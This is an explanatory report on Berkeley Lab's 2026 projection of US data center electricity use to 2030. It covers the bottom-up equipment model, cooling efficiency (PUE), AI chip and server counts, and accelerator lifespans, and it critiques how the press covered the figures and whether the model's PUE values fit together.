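# Berkeley Lab's 2026 projection of US data center electricity use to 2030

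## What did Berkeley Lab project for 2030?

In June 2026, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US Department of Energy research laboratory, published a projection of US data center electricity use up to 2030. Data centers house computers and the equipment that stores their data, connects them and cools them. Their electricity use has become a public issue because companies are quickly installing computers for artificial intelligence, and these use a lot of power.

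Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's total use. In their central scenario, the Reference Case, data centers use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent of the total. Their outer bounds for 2030 are 521 TWh (9.5 percent) and 843 TWh (15.3 percent). The 2024 and 2030 figures both come from a model based on equipment counts, not electricity meter readings, so the 2024 figure is also an estimate.

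### Units and machines

A terawatt-hour, a trillion watt-hours, measures energy used over a period, here a year. A gigawatt (GW), a billion watts, measures power at one moment. In *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, similarly distinguishes a power plant's generation, which accumulates over time, from its capacity, the most it can supply at a given moment.

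A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant load of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh in a year. Annual use of 192 TWh is therefore an average draw of about 22 GW, and 649 TWh is about 74 GW. A figure in gigawatts is ambiguous unless it is labeled as an average or a maximum. Much discussion of data centers concerns the maximum, which is a good deal higher.

The average US residential customer used 865 kilowatt-hours a month in 2024, according to EIA. At that rate, data centers used as much electricity that year as 18.5 million homes, and in the Reference Case they would use as much in 2030 as about 62.5 million homes. EIA's *Use of electricity* puts total US consumption in 2025 at about 4,200 TWh, of which households bought about 1,510 TWh. Data centers in 2030 would therefore use about 43 percent as much electricity as all US households bought in 2025.

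The projection centers on servers, computers that provide data or computing to other computers over a network. A conventional server uses central processing units, the general-purpose chips also found in laptops. A server for AI work usually also has AI accelerators, chips that specialize in the calculations AI models need. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and AMD sell on the open market. The rest are application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own data centers.

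AI servers do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds a model from large amounts of data and keeps servers busy for long periods. Inference runs the finished model to answer users, so its load varies with the number of people asking. The distinction matters for electricity use because idle servers still draw power. Smith and colleagues expect inference to take a growing share of AI computing through 2030.

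### Scenario and prediction

Energy agencies tend to stress that a scenario, which works out what would happen under certain assumptions, is not a prediction. EIA says the results of its long-range projections, the *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), "are not predictions of what will happen", and adds that nobody should regard its baseline case as the most likely one.

Smith and colleagues come closer to a prediction with their Reference Case. They introduced it partly because Berkeley Lab's previous report on the subject, from December 2024 (the "2024 Report"), gave only a range, with no central expected value. They built it from the data they consider most informative, so it seems fair to read its 649 TWh as their best estimate if present trends continue.

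The scenarios assume no technological breakthrough or sharp change in the market. They also leave out changes in supply chains, regulation and the availability of grid power, on the grounds that any estimate of these would be speculative. The model assumes that every server bought is switched on, so a shortage of grid connections cannot slow the projected growth.

Smith and colleagues attach no probability to the outer range of 521 to 843 TWh. They calculated the low end by setting every assumption they varied to its low value, and the high end by setting every one to its high value. They think it unlikely that all of them would go the same way together, so the range is wide for the assumptions it covers. But it doesn't account for events they left out, such as a serious chip shortage or a collapse in AI spending, which could still put the real figure below 521 TWh.

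### Authors, data and scope

Eight researchers in Berkeley Lab's Energy Analysis Division wrote the June 2026 report, with funding from the Department of Energy's Industrial Technologies Office. Sarah Smith is the first author, and the last is Arman Shehabi, who was first author of the 2024 Report. The new report keeps the 2024 Report's model but replaces much of the data, especially the data on AI equipment. Its full title ends in "2025 Update", which matches the age of the data rather than the publication date.

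Most of that data comes from companies that sell market research. Berkeley Lab bought figures from the International Data Corporation (IDC) on past and forecast shipments of servers and chips. Omdia gave the lab free access to products it normally sells, and the lab also thanks S&P Global for input data in the acknowledgements. Anyone rerunning the calculation would need the same proprietary datasets.

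Shipment data cannot settle some questions, such as how heavily AI servers are used or how long they last. For these, the researchers used published measurements where they existed and otherwise asked people in the industry. They held a workshop in October 2025 at a summit of the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data center hardware, and consulted several experts individually. The list of sources identifies all but one of those experts only by job title. This was probably necessary to get frank answers, but it makes the answers hard for outsiders to check.

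The main shipment records cover the first three quarters of 2025, and the forecasts reflect what analysts knew that November. Smith and colleagues therefore treat 2024 as the last historical year, and their 2025 figure combines records and projections. Forecasts in this market can change a lot within months. James (2026), in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*, reported in July that the research firm BloombergNEF had raised its projection of US data center demand in 2035 by 83 percent since December.

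Berkeley Lab's total covers servers, data storage and network equipment, plus cooling and power distribution in the buildings that house them. It excludes cryptocurrency mining. EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, includes mining in its 2026 estimates, which accounts for part of any gap between its numbers and Berkeley Lab's.

### Two confusions in the press coverage

The two percentages for 2030 reported in the news in June 2026, 11.8 percent and as much as 15 percent, both come from Smith and colleagues. The first is their Reference Case, and the second is their upper bound, rounded down from 15.3 percent.

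The misunderstanding could arise from an article in Utility Dive, a trade publication, about a commentary on electricity prices by Columbia University researchers. The article credits the range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent to Berkeley Lab but omits the central figure. It also cites another Berkeley Lab study, which the Columbia researchers used. That study covers retail prices and utilities' requests to raise them, and neither percentage comes from it.

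The other confusion is between growth in data centers' electricity use and growth in their share of US power. *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) correctly states in its body that data centers could "more than double their share" of US power. The share rises from 4.7 to 11.8 percent, a factor of about 2.5, and even the lower bound of 9.5 percent is twice the 2024 share. But the headline understates the growth in electricity use, which more than doubles in every scenario in the June 2026 report. Use rises from 192 to 649 TWh, a factor of about 3.4, with a factor of 2.7 at the lower bound and 4.4 at the upper bound.

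The two factors differ because the rest of the country is also expected to use more electricity. Smith and colleagues take their 2030 total from a forecast by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the grid. Their figures imply that US consumption rises from roughly 4,100 TWh in 2024 to roughly 5,500 TWh in 2030, a factor of about 1.35. Dividing the 3.4-fold growth in data center use by 1.35 gives the 2.5-fold growth in data centers' share. The terawatt-hours are more useful for estimating how many power plants and lines the growth might require, while the share is the better guide to how large data centers will be relative to the grid's other customers.

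A photo caption in the same article says data centers will make up more than 40 percent of demand growth over the next five years. That figure is not Berkeley Lab's. Smith and colleagues put data centers' share of the growth from 2024 to 2030 at 33 percent.

### Growth from year to year

Smith and colleagues estimate that US data center electricity use grew 14 percent in 2024. In their Reference Case, it grows 22 percent in 2025 and 29 percent in 2026, then about 21 percent a year until 2030. They also project use of 464 TWh in 2028. The 2025 and 2026 values below are calculated from the growth rates, and the last two rows show two-year averages.

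| Period | Use at end of period (TWh) | Growth per year | Added per year (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2025 | about 234 | 22% | about 42 |
| 2025 to 2026 | about 302 | 29% | about 68 |
| 2026 to 2028 | 464 | about 24% | about 81 |
| 2028 to 2030 | 649 | about 18% | about 92 |

Projected growth averages 21 percent a year, slowing from about 24 percent a year before 2028 to about 18 percent after it. Even so, each year adds more terawatt-hours than the one before. By the end of the decade, data centers alone would be adding more each year than the increase in all US retail electricity sales between 2024 and 2025, which EIA puts at about 83 TWh.

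S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) provides a rough outside check on the start of this path. It includes an estimate from the firm's 451 Research unit that grid power supplied to US data centers grew 25 percent in 2025, close to Berkeley Lab's 22 percent. The agreement is encouraging but limited evidence, because 451 Research counts cryptocurrency mining and S&P Global supplied some of Berkeley Lab's data. The levels also differ: 451 Research gives 64.4 GW for 2025, and a constant draw of that size would come to about 564 TWh, more than double the 234 TWh in the table. Mining is unlikely to account for all of that difference. The 64.4 GW is more plausibly closer to a maximum than to an average.

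In the model, the growth comes mainly from AI servers, which use 55 percent of all data center electricity in the 2030 Reference Case. Companies buy more of them each year, and the average new server has a higher rated power (the maximum it can draw, according to its maker).

Electricity use rises even though each generation of chips performs more computations per unit of energy than the last. Smith and colleagues explain that demand for computing grows faster than efficiency improves. For example, if a new chip does twice as much work per watt-hour and operators respond by running three times as much work, their electricity use rises by half.

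This is a convincing account of recent years, when efficiency improved and consumption rose anyway, but it is more of an assumption for the years to 2030. The model multiplies numbers of servers by the power they draw, and it has no term for the amount of computing they do. If better chips, or AI models that need less computation, led companies to order fewer servers, the projection would fall only after IDC's analysts lowered their shipment forecasts.

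## How does the model turn equipment shipments into electricity use?

Berkeley Lab's model is "bottom-up", meaning that it adds up the electricity use of individual pieces of equipment to reach a national total. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes the full method, and an appendix to the June 2026 report by Smith and colleagues gives the main equations. For each kind of equipment, the model multiplies the number of machines in service by their estimated average power draw and the hours in a year. It then adds the electricity that the building itself uses.

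### From shipments to terawatt-hours

The count of machines in service is the installed base, meaning all equipment switched on in a given year:

*installed base = last year's installed base + this year's shipments − this year's retirements*

The model retires each year's servers after a fixed service life. In the Reference Case, servers with AI accelerators last five years, so their installed base in 2030 is everything shipped from 2026 to 2030. The installed base therefore responds slowly to changes in buying. If companies had bought a million servers a year for many years and then doubled their orders, the installed base would rise from 5 million to 6 million in the first year and take five years to reach 10 million.

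Next comes the average power of each kind of server over the year. For conventional servers, the formula is:

*average power = idle power + utilization × (maximum power − idle power)*

A server that runs at 30 percent of its computing capacity therefore draws its idle power plus 30 percent of the gap between idle and maximum. For servers with accelerators, the model first scales the manufacturer's rated power down to a more realistic working level:

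*operational power = scaling factor × rated power*

*average power = (share of time working × operational power) + (share of time idle × idle power)*

Apart from the scaling, this is the same formula in a different arrangement. The third step adds up all the kinds of equipment:

*equipment energy = sum of (installed base × average power × 8,760 hours)*

The last step multiplies this by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment alone:

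*total electricity = equipment energy × PUE*

Smith and colleagues expect the average four-GPU server to draw slightly more than 2 kilowatts by 2030. A million AI servers averaging 2 kilowatts each would together draw 2 GW, or 17.5 TWh over the 8,760 hours in a year. Smith and colleagues use a PUE of 1.136 for facilities serving AI in 2030, which brings the total to about 19.9 TWh, including 2.4 TWh for cooling and other overhead. With a PUE of 1.5, the total would be 26.3 TWh.

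The model multiplies its estimates together, so their errors compound. If the server count, the average power and the PUE were each 10 percent too high, the total would be 33 percent too high.

Timing is a smaller complication. The installed base includes a whole calendar year's shipments, so it describes the stock at the end of December. Multiplying that stock by 8,760 hours would count a server delivered in the autumn as running all year. Shehabi and colleagues say they allow for this in their totals, but the equations in the June 2026 appendix do not include this correction. An estimate rebuilt from those equations alone would be somewhat too high, especially in years when the stock is growing fast.

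### Conventional servers, storage and networking

Smith and colleagues modeled nearly everything except AI servers the same way the 2024 Report did. They extended the older data to 2030 where it stopped at 2028.

Shehabi and colleagues sort conventional servers by the number of processors. For two-processor servers, the most common type, they use a maximum power of 600 watts in 2023, rising to 782 watts by 2028. The 2023 figure is the average from a database they chose because its servers were more ordinary than those in another database, where test results averaged about 750 watts. The servers in that other database had around 150 processor cores per chip, but shipment data indicated that typical servers had much closer to 50. Industry analysts had suggested 1,000 watts or more.

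Shehabi and colleagues assume that by 2027 server utilization reaches 20 percent in companies' own data centers and 35 percent in colocation facilities, which rent space, power and cooling to customers with their own servers. It reaches 50 percent in hyperscale facilities, the very large data centers of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Electricity use rises more slowly than utilization because servers draw power even when idle. A 600-watt server that uses 36 percent of its maximum power when idle, the report's figure for 2023, averages 293 watts at 20 percent utilization and 408 watts at 50 percent. At the higher level it does two and a half times as much work for 39 percent more electricity, which helps to explain why the move to large facilities kept consumption nearly flat in the early and mid-2010s.

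Smith and colleagues describe only one change to the power assumptions for conventional servers, which is that idle power can't fall below 30 percent of maximum power. It fell to 27 percent by 2028 in the 2024 Report. That report also kept the total number of servers fixed, so a scenario with fewer GPUs had more conventional servers. Smith and colleagues removed this constraint, so a scenario with fewer GPUs now has fewer servers overall.

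For storage, the model converts terabytes shipped, taken from market data, into a number of drives, then multiplies that number by watts per drive. Hard disks use about 6.4 watts each in 2025, and flash drives use about 11. These are industry averages, because a drive's actual consumption depends on how often it reads and writes data, which nobody can track across the whole industry. Shehabi and colleagues projected that nearly 340 million drives would be in use by the end of 2028, consuming only 22 TWh a year.

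For networking, the model counts the ports on ordinary network switches and assigns each port a wattage based on its speed. It then adds InfiniBand switches, which connect AI servers at very high speed, at 700 watts each. The 2024 Report projected 1.8 million of these switches by 2028, and at that wattage they would use about 11 TWh a year, nearly half of all networking electricity. The model counts electricity used by the connections between chips inside an AI server as part of the server's own use.

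Smith and colleagues acknowledge that networking equipment is using more power, so they checked whether the old assumptions still held. They compared their split between servers, storage and networking with Omdia's estimates of global power capacity and found the two very similar. This gives some support for the proportions but less for the absolute amounts. Omdia also supplies some of the model's other inputs, so the check isn't fully independent.

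### Cooling and PUE

A PUE of 1.2 means that for every kilowatt-hour used for computing, another 0.2 kilowatt-hours go to cooling, fans, pumps and power distribution losses. This example comes from *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* (2026), a summary of research funded by Amazon Web Services, published on the website of Jonathan Koomey, who co-wrote the 2024 Report. At the lowest possible PUE, 1.0, all the electricity would go to computing.

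No one measures PUE across all US data centers, so Berkeley Lab simulates it. Shehabi and colleagues defined 18 combinations of facility type and cooling system and drew 50 sets of operating conditions for each. They simulated each set over a typical year of weather at 965 US weather stations. They combined the results with estimates of where data centers are and which cooling systems they have to get national averages. They estimated the mix of cooling systems partly from manufacturers' revenue, since there is no national inventory of them.

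Large facilities have lower PUEs than small ones for several reasons. Shehabi and colleagues assume that backup power units in the smallest sites, such as server rooms and network closets, waste 15 to 23 percent of the electricity passing through them, compared with 1 to 10 percent in hyperscale and AI facilities. Large operators also tolerate a wider range of temperatures, so they can cool with outside air for more of the year. Many AI servers use liquid cooling, which works at higher temperatures than air cooling and so relies less on energy-intensive compressors. The model's PUE for AI facilities is 1.145 in 2024 and 1.136 in 2030.

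PUE also depends on who owns the equipment. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* points out that a company that controls both the servers and the building can design them to work together. A colocation company has to cool whatever servers its customers bring. Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) reports that this large colocation company's worldwide average PUE fell from 1.54 in 2019 to 1.39 in 2024.

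The main weakness of the simulation is that it assumes cooling systems work as designed, which Shehabi and colleagues admit they rarely do. For example, air conditioners in the same room can work against each other, with some adding moisture to the air while others remove it. This assumption alone would make the simulated PUEs too low. But many of the operating conditions came from studies of older data centers, and efficiency has improved since, which would make the PUEs too high. For this reason, the researchers used the middle of the simulated range, and they adjusted the results until they agreed with the values that companies report. That seems sensible, but it means the simulation can't be used to check those values independently.

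### Where the electricity goes

Smith and colleagues project that AI servers will use 55 percent of data center electricity and 84 percent of all server electricity in the 2030 Reference Case. They put the national average PUE at 1.36. These figures are enough to estimate how the 649 TWh is divided.

| Use in 2030 | TWh (approximate) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 357 | 55% |
| Conventional servers | 68 | 10% |
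| Storage and networking | 52 | 8% |
| Cooling, power distribution and other infrastructure | 172 | 26% |

The shares add up to 99 percent because of rounding. The figure for storage and networking is the total minus the other rows, and it is plausible. Networking used 4.5 percent of the total in 2024, and Smith and colleagues expect its share to stay roughly constant, which would be about 29 TWh in 2030. That leaves about 23 TWh for storage, close to the 2024 Report's 22 TWh for 2028.

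The Reference Case has nearly 19 million AI servers and 29.6 million conventional ones in 2030. Dividing each group's energy use by its number of servers gives an average draw of a little over 2 kilowatts for an AI server and about 260 watts for a conventional one, or roughly eight times as much for the AI server.

Conventional servers also contribute little to growth. Shehabi and colleagues estimated that they used nearly 60 TWh in 2023, compared with the 68 TWh implied for 2030. Worldwide, the shift toward AI appears to be at an earlier stage. The technology research company Gartner (2026) forecast that AI-optimized servers would use 31 percent of data center electricity in 2026 and overtake conventional servers in 2027.

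Infrastructure (cooling and power distribution) accounts for a falling share of electricity use, from 36 percent in 2018 to 31 percent in 2024 and about 26 percent in 2030, as the average PUE drops from 1.55 to 1.45 to 1.36. Its consumption would still rise from about 60 TWh in 2024 to 172 TWh in 2030, nearly as much as all US data centers used in 2024.

### Do the PUE figures fit together?

The two PUE values for 2030, 1.136 for facilities serving AI and 1.36 for the country, are hard to reconcile. Dividing 649 TWh by 1.36 gives 477 TWh of equipment energy. AI servers use 357 TWh of this, about three quarters. If they all ran at a PUE of 1.136, they would need 49 TWh of infrastructure energy. The remaining equipment, which uses 120 TWh, would then need 123 TWh of infrastructure energy, so its PUE would be just over 2.

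Rounding can't explain this. Even with the largest possible rounding errors in the 55 percent and the 1.36, the PUE for everything else would be between about 1.97 and 2.08.

A PUE of 2 would be very poor for 2030. Shehabi's (2025) slide presentation, *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report*, describes values of 2 to 3 as common at the time of Berkeley Lab's 2007 report. Most conventional servers are no longer in buildings that inefficient. The 2024 Report projected that hyperscale and colocation facilities would hold 85 percent of all servers by 2028, and it estimated that their average PUE was already below 1.4 in 2023.

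Perhaps not all AI servers run at a PUE of 1.136. The 2024 Report assigns half of the servers with accelerators to hyperscale facilities and half to large colocation facilities. It treats them as a separate "AI" category with its own mix of air and liquid cooling, so the low PUE applies in both. AI servers without accelerators go 80 percent to hyperscale facilities and 20 percent to large colocation, apparently at the ordinary PUE of each. These servers draw much less power, so they can account for only a small part of the gap. For the rest of the industry to have a PUE of 1.5, AI servers as a group would have to average about 1.31.

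How the average is weighted could explain more. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average PUE from a worldwide survey of 1.52 if every facility counts equally, but 1.36 if larger facilities count for more.

Berkeley Lab's published average PUEs match averages weighted by the number of servers rather than by energy. In 2024, 4.2 million of the 30.9 million servers had accelerators. Giving those servers a PUE of 1.145 and all others 1.5 produces the published average of 1.45. For 2030, using 1.136 for AI servers and 1.5 for the others produces the published average of 1.36.

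Weighting PUE by energy is the right way to calculate total electricity, because a server that draws eight times as much power also needs far more cooling. With the same PUEs of 1.136 and 1.5, the energy-weighted average for 2030 would be about 1.23, and the total would be about 586 TWh, some 10 percent below the Reference Case.

This does not prove that 649 TWh is too high. Smith and colleagues do not state how they weighted the average PUE, and the match in both years may be a coincidence. Some evidence also counts against the server-count explanation. Smith and colleagues attribute the falling PUE to a shift in server energy toward efficient facilities, and their equation applies a separate PUE to each type of data center, which would weight the average by energy automatically. However, their 2030 average of 1.36 is slightly above the range of 1.15 to 1.35 that Shehabi and colleagues gave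 for 2028, even though AI facilities keep gaining share and Smith and colleagues expect no meaningful change in those facilities' PUE. A table of equipment energy and PUE by facility type would show whether the average was weighted by server count or by energy.

Each 0.1 change in national PUE changes projected electricity use in 2030 by about 48 TWh. The 2024 Report varied PUE by 10 percent in either direction for future years. Smith and colleagues hold it fixed in every scenario, saying that they have reliable data for it and have received no feedback suggesting a change.

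### Strengths and limits of counting equipment

A bottom-up model shows where growth in electricity use comes from. Unlike a forecast that extends past consumption, it can separate the effects of AI servers from those of conventional ones, and the effects of better cooling from those of slower equipment purchases. Researchers can also correct it one input at a time. When new data showed fewer GPU shipments in 2023 and 2024 than the 2024 Report had assumed, Smith and colleagues could lower their estimates for those years without changing the rest of the calculation.

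Forecasts based on planned data centers may include projects that have not yet chosen a power supplier and may never be built. Counting equipment also avoids this problem, because a server shipment is a much better indicator of actual electricity use than a developer's request for power.

The method depends on accurate inputs, though, and hardware trends can be badly wrong when extended too far. Berkeley Lab's 2016 report assumed that the power of the largest servers would grow 7 percent a year, reaching 20 kilowatts by 2020. Shehabi and colleagues found that the most powerful machines on the market drew about half that, and they now assume 10 kilowatts for every year. Such servers are a tiny part of the stock, but the error had noticeably raised the earlier totals.

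Shipments can also support a forecast for only a limited number of years. In his slides, Shehabi says that projections of three to four years can draw on chip orders and facilities already under construction, and that longer ones are "anyone's guess". By that standard, a projection to 2030 from data ending in late 2025 goes about a year too far.

The model is less useful for planning a local grid. It multiplies average power by all the hours in a year, so it doesn't estimate demand on the hottest afternoon, when the grid may be under the most strain. Shehabi also lists the limited data on data centers' locations, sizes and electricity suppliers as a key gap. A national total can be about right even if the estimate for one utility's territory is far off.

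The biggest gap is measured electricity use to compare with the model's results, which is missing even for past years. EIA has started to collect some. In March 2026, it announced voluntary pilot studies of 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). The questionnaire covers electricity consumption and servers. With both kinds of data for the same building, researchers could test Berkeley Lab's formula directly, including its assumptions about average power and PUE.

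EIA's administrator told senators in a letter that the pilots are a necessary step toward a mandatory national survey, and the agency plans a second round in at least three more states. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) objected that the first round is voluntary and that companies need to report on only one data center each. The objection is serious for anyone hoping to check the national estimate, because companies that choose which building to report on may well choose an efficient one.

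## How many AI chips will be running in 2030?

AI servers dominate the 2030 total, so the projection depends heavily on how many servers companies buy and how long they keep them running. Berkeley Lab takes the purchase figures from market researchers and assumes a service life.

IDC supplies two datasets. One tracks shipments of all kinds of servers, and the other tracks data center chips, including AI accelerators, with forecasts to 2030. Omdia estimates worldwide accelerator shipments up to 2026 and how many AI servers of each model companies buy.

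### From revenue to chips

Chip companies report their revenue but seldom their unit sales. Smith and colleagues describe how analysts estimate those sales. The analysts gather production plans from server makers, spending data from chip factories and output data from makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators need. They forecast total revenue, then convert it to units using estimates of the average price and product mix for each quarter.

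IDC and Omdia sell their data, but Epoch AI, a research organization, publishes a similar calculation for past sales in *AI Chip Sales*. The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed price. For example, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million of its Hopper generation of GPUs (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that Hopper revenue was closer to $126 billion, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000.

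ASICs are harder to count. Google doesn't disclose how many of its TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips. It then divides that spending by a price based on production costs and Broadcom's likely profit margin. Even for chips already sold, most of Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals span about a factor of two. A forecast for 2030 also requires prices for products that don't exist yet. Smith and colleagues consider the forecasts especially uncertain beyond the six months to two years that product orders cover.

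IDC's count for 2024 looks somewhat high compared with Nvidia's sales figure. Of the 7 million accelerators IDC counted that year, about 5.1 million were GPUs, mostly H100s and H200s. That implies US data centers added more than 2.5 million Hopper chips in one year, while Nvidia sold 4 million in about three years to the whole world outside China. Both figures can be right only if the United States took most of the supply in Hopper's best year. The 2024 chips will have left the model's installed base by 2030, but IDC used the same methods to forecast later years.

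### From chips to servers

| | 2024 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators shipped in the year | about 7 million | 19 million |
| Accelerated servers shipped in the year | about 1.5 million | 4.4 million |
| All servers shipped in the year | 5.9 million | 10.6 million |
| AI servers in service | 4.2 million | nearly 19 million |

The 2024 figure in the last row covers only servers with accelerators. The model also includes some AI servers that have only ordinary processors, and calculates their number using a ratio to the number of servers with accelerators.

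To convert chip counts into server counts, Smith and colleagues assume that each ASIC server holds six chips before 2026 and five from then on. They assign GPUs to servers that hold two, four or eight. Nvidia's newer chips mostly come in racks such as the NVL72, in which 72 GPUs share power and cooling. In the model, each NVL72 counts as 18 servers with four GPUs each.

The figure of 4.4 million servers in 2030 is easy to reproduce. ASICs make up about 27 percent of accelerators that year, or 5.1 million chips, and fill about 1 million servers. The other 13.9 million chips are GPUs. A little over 80 percent of these are advanced models, which fill about 2.8 million servers at four chips per server. The older GPUs fill roughly another half million.

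Assuming a five-year life, the nearly 19 million AI servers in use in 2030 are those bought from 2026 to 2030, an average of 3.8 million a year. Smith and colleagues also report that the total would be 16 million with a four-year life, so about 3 million must be bought in 2026. Shipments therefore double between 2024 and 2026, then grow by a little under half by 2030. Only about a third of the 2030 stock is bought within two years of IDC's late-2025 forecast, the period for which analysts have some orders to guide them.

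### Fewer and larger chips

IDC's chip forecast has changed a good deal across the editions Berkeley Lab has bought. Recent editions put GPU and ASIC shipments in 2030 as much as 50 percent lower than earlier editions did. But IDC's revenue forecast rose substantially over the second half of 2025. Smith and colleagues attribute the contrast to a shift to fewer, more expensive and more powerful chips. This is consistent with Epoch AI's price estimates of about $25,000 for a Hopper GPU in 2025, compared with $38,000 to $49,000 for one of Nvidia's newer B300 chips in a rack-scale system.

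Other firms' revenue forecasts have risen even faster. In an early forecast, reported in UKTIN's *Omdia*, Omdia expected the market for AI data center chips to reach $151 billion in 2029. TechInsights' *Narrative* (January 2026) forecast more than $800 billion for 2030. The two firms may define the market differently, but the early forecast was clearly far too low. NVIDIA alone had data center revenue of $107.6 billion, including networking equipment, in the three months to October 2026.

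Part of the fall in units comes from a change in what IDC counts. A GPU contains one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and newer GPUs contain more of them. People can easily confuse dies with GPUs. When Huang spoke publicly of 6 million GPUs of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, he was counting dies. Each Blackwell GPU has two dies, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million GPUs.

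IDC's analysts told Berkeley Lab that they forecast future high-end GPUs in B300-equivalents, units with the same number and size of dies as the B300. A later GPU with four dies of that size would count as two B300s. The analysts reason that the supply of dies currently limits the market, so total die production should stay close to the forecast however manufacturers package the dies. Power consumption scales with die size, so the electricity estimate should hold as well. The 19 million accelerators and 4.4 million servers projected for 2030 are therefore partly notional, and the number of physical products could be much lower with no change in electricity use.

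This is a sensible way to handle chips whose specifications nobody knows. But manufacturers could push more power through each square millimeter of silicon, which would make the model underestimate electricity use. Die supply might also stop limiting how many chips are running, if chip factories expand faster than expected or data centers run out of power first.

The B300 was a good choice of unit for 2026. The market research firm TrendForce expected Blackwell chips, led by the B300, to make up more than 70 percent of Nvidia's high-end shipments that year, according to I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments*. The B300 may suit later years less well, because Nvidia has begun selling its next generation, Vera Rubin. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that Vera Rubin earned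 $20 billion in its first quarter on sale.

### Are all the ASICs in the United States?

IDC estimates ASIC shipments only worldwide and uses those totals as its US forecast. The Reference Case follows IDC, so it counts every ASIC as being in the United States. Some are certainly abroad. Smith and colleagues note that Google sells computing time on TPUs in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. They found no data on how many ASICs are abroad, so they did not adjust the number.

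The projection is too high because it counts ASICs that are abroad as if they were in the US. In the High ASIC scenario, adding 15 percent to ASIC shipments raises electricity use in 2030 by 15 TWh, so ASIC servers and their cooling must use about 100 TWh in the Reference Case. For every 10 percent of the ASICs that are actually abroad, the projected total should be about 10 TWh, or 1.5 percent, lower.

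Spending data offer a rough guide to the share of ASICs abroad. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) puts the US share of worldwide AI infrastructure spending at 75.7 percent. If ASICs were spread the same way, the Reference Case would be about 24 TWh too high. The true share abroad could be lower, since the main buyers are American companies, but it's hard to assume that it's negligible given how much capacity Google has. Epoch AI estimates that Google, thanks to its TPUs, held more AI computing capacity than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025.

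Omdia forecasts many more ASICs worldwide than IDC does, and if Omdia is right, the Reference Case has too few. Smith and colleagues suspect that Omdia includes ASICs unrelated to AI, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. They built the High ASIC scenario to come closer to Omdia's numbers.

The Consolidated Deployment scenario lowers shipments of both GPUs and ASICs by 15 percent, which reduces electricity use in 2030 to 578 TWh, nearly 11 percent below the Reference Case. Smith and colleagues lower shipments because analysts may keep cutting their unit forecasts as each chip becomes more powerful, and because some of the accelerators in the data may be outside the United States. The 15 percent cut seems modest given that past revisions reached 50 percent, but fewer, more powerful chips would not necessarily use less electricity.

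This scenario also implies a higher PUE for AI servers than the 1.136 that Smith and colleagues give for facilities serving AI. Fifteen percent of the 357 TWh that AI servers use is about 54 TWh, but the total falls by 71 TWh. The other 17 TWh must be cooling and power distribution, which implies a PUE of about 1.33. Rounding can't explain the difference. If 1.136 is right for all AI servers, the Reference Case is some 70 TWh too high.

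### How long do accelerators last?

The Reference Case assumes a five-year life, which IDC and Omdia report as typical of servers now in use. Published claims about lifespan range from one year to more than eight.

The best-known claim that AI chips have a short lifespan comes from a 2024 Tom's Hardware article by Shilov, which Smith and colleagues cite as a reason for testing a four-year lifespan. Shilov reports a Google architect's view that data center GPUs last one to three years under heavy use. Goedecke, a blogger, traced the claim to a social media post in which an anonymous investor quoted an anonymous architect. This is very weak evidence for a figure that could change national electricity projections.

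The article also uses failure data from Meta, which recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Shilov extrapolates this to a failure rate of about 9 percent a year, or 27 percent over three years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, objects that Meta counted interrupted jobs, and that most memory errors need only a restart and a small software repair.

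Zeoli prefers records of cards that operators physically replaced. At a US supercomputing center, staff replaced 0.36 percent of A100 GPUs a year and 0.82 percent of H100s. These rates are imprecise because they are based on only six replacements, and the H100s had been running for only 146 days. But even a rate several times higher would leave most chips working after five years. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 27,756 older V100 GPUs ran at over 80 percent utilization for five and a half years, and only 0.4 percent of them had a serious memory error.

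Zeoli cites cloud companies as evidence that chips have long lives. Google withdrew its last P100 GPUs in September 2026, nine years after the chip came out, and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight years. A Google executive said in 2025 that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully utilized. These cases show that chips can last that long, but not how long they last on average. Google may have bought some of its P100s years after the launch, and it may have scrapped others long before 2026.

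Companies can also switch off chips that still work. An A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour by Zeoli's figures and costs about $0.40 an hour to run, so its owner has good reason to keep it running. But a company that can't get more power may have reason to replace it, because more efficient new chips would do more computing on the same grid connection.

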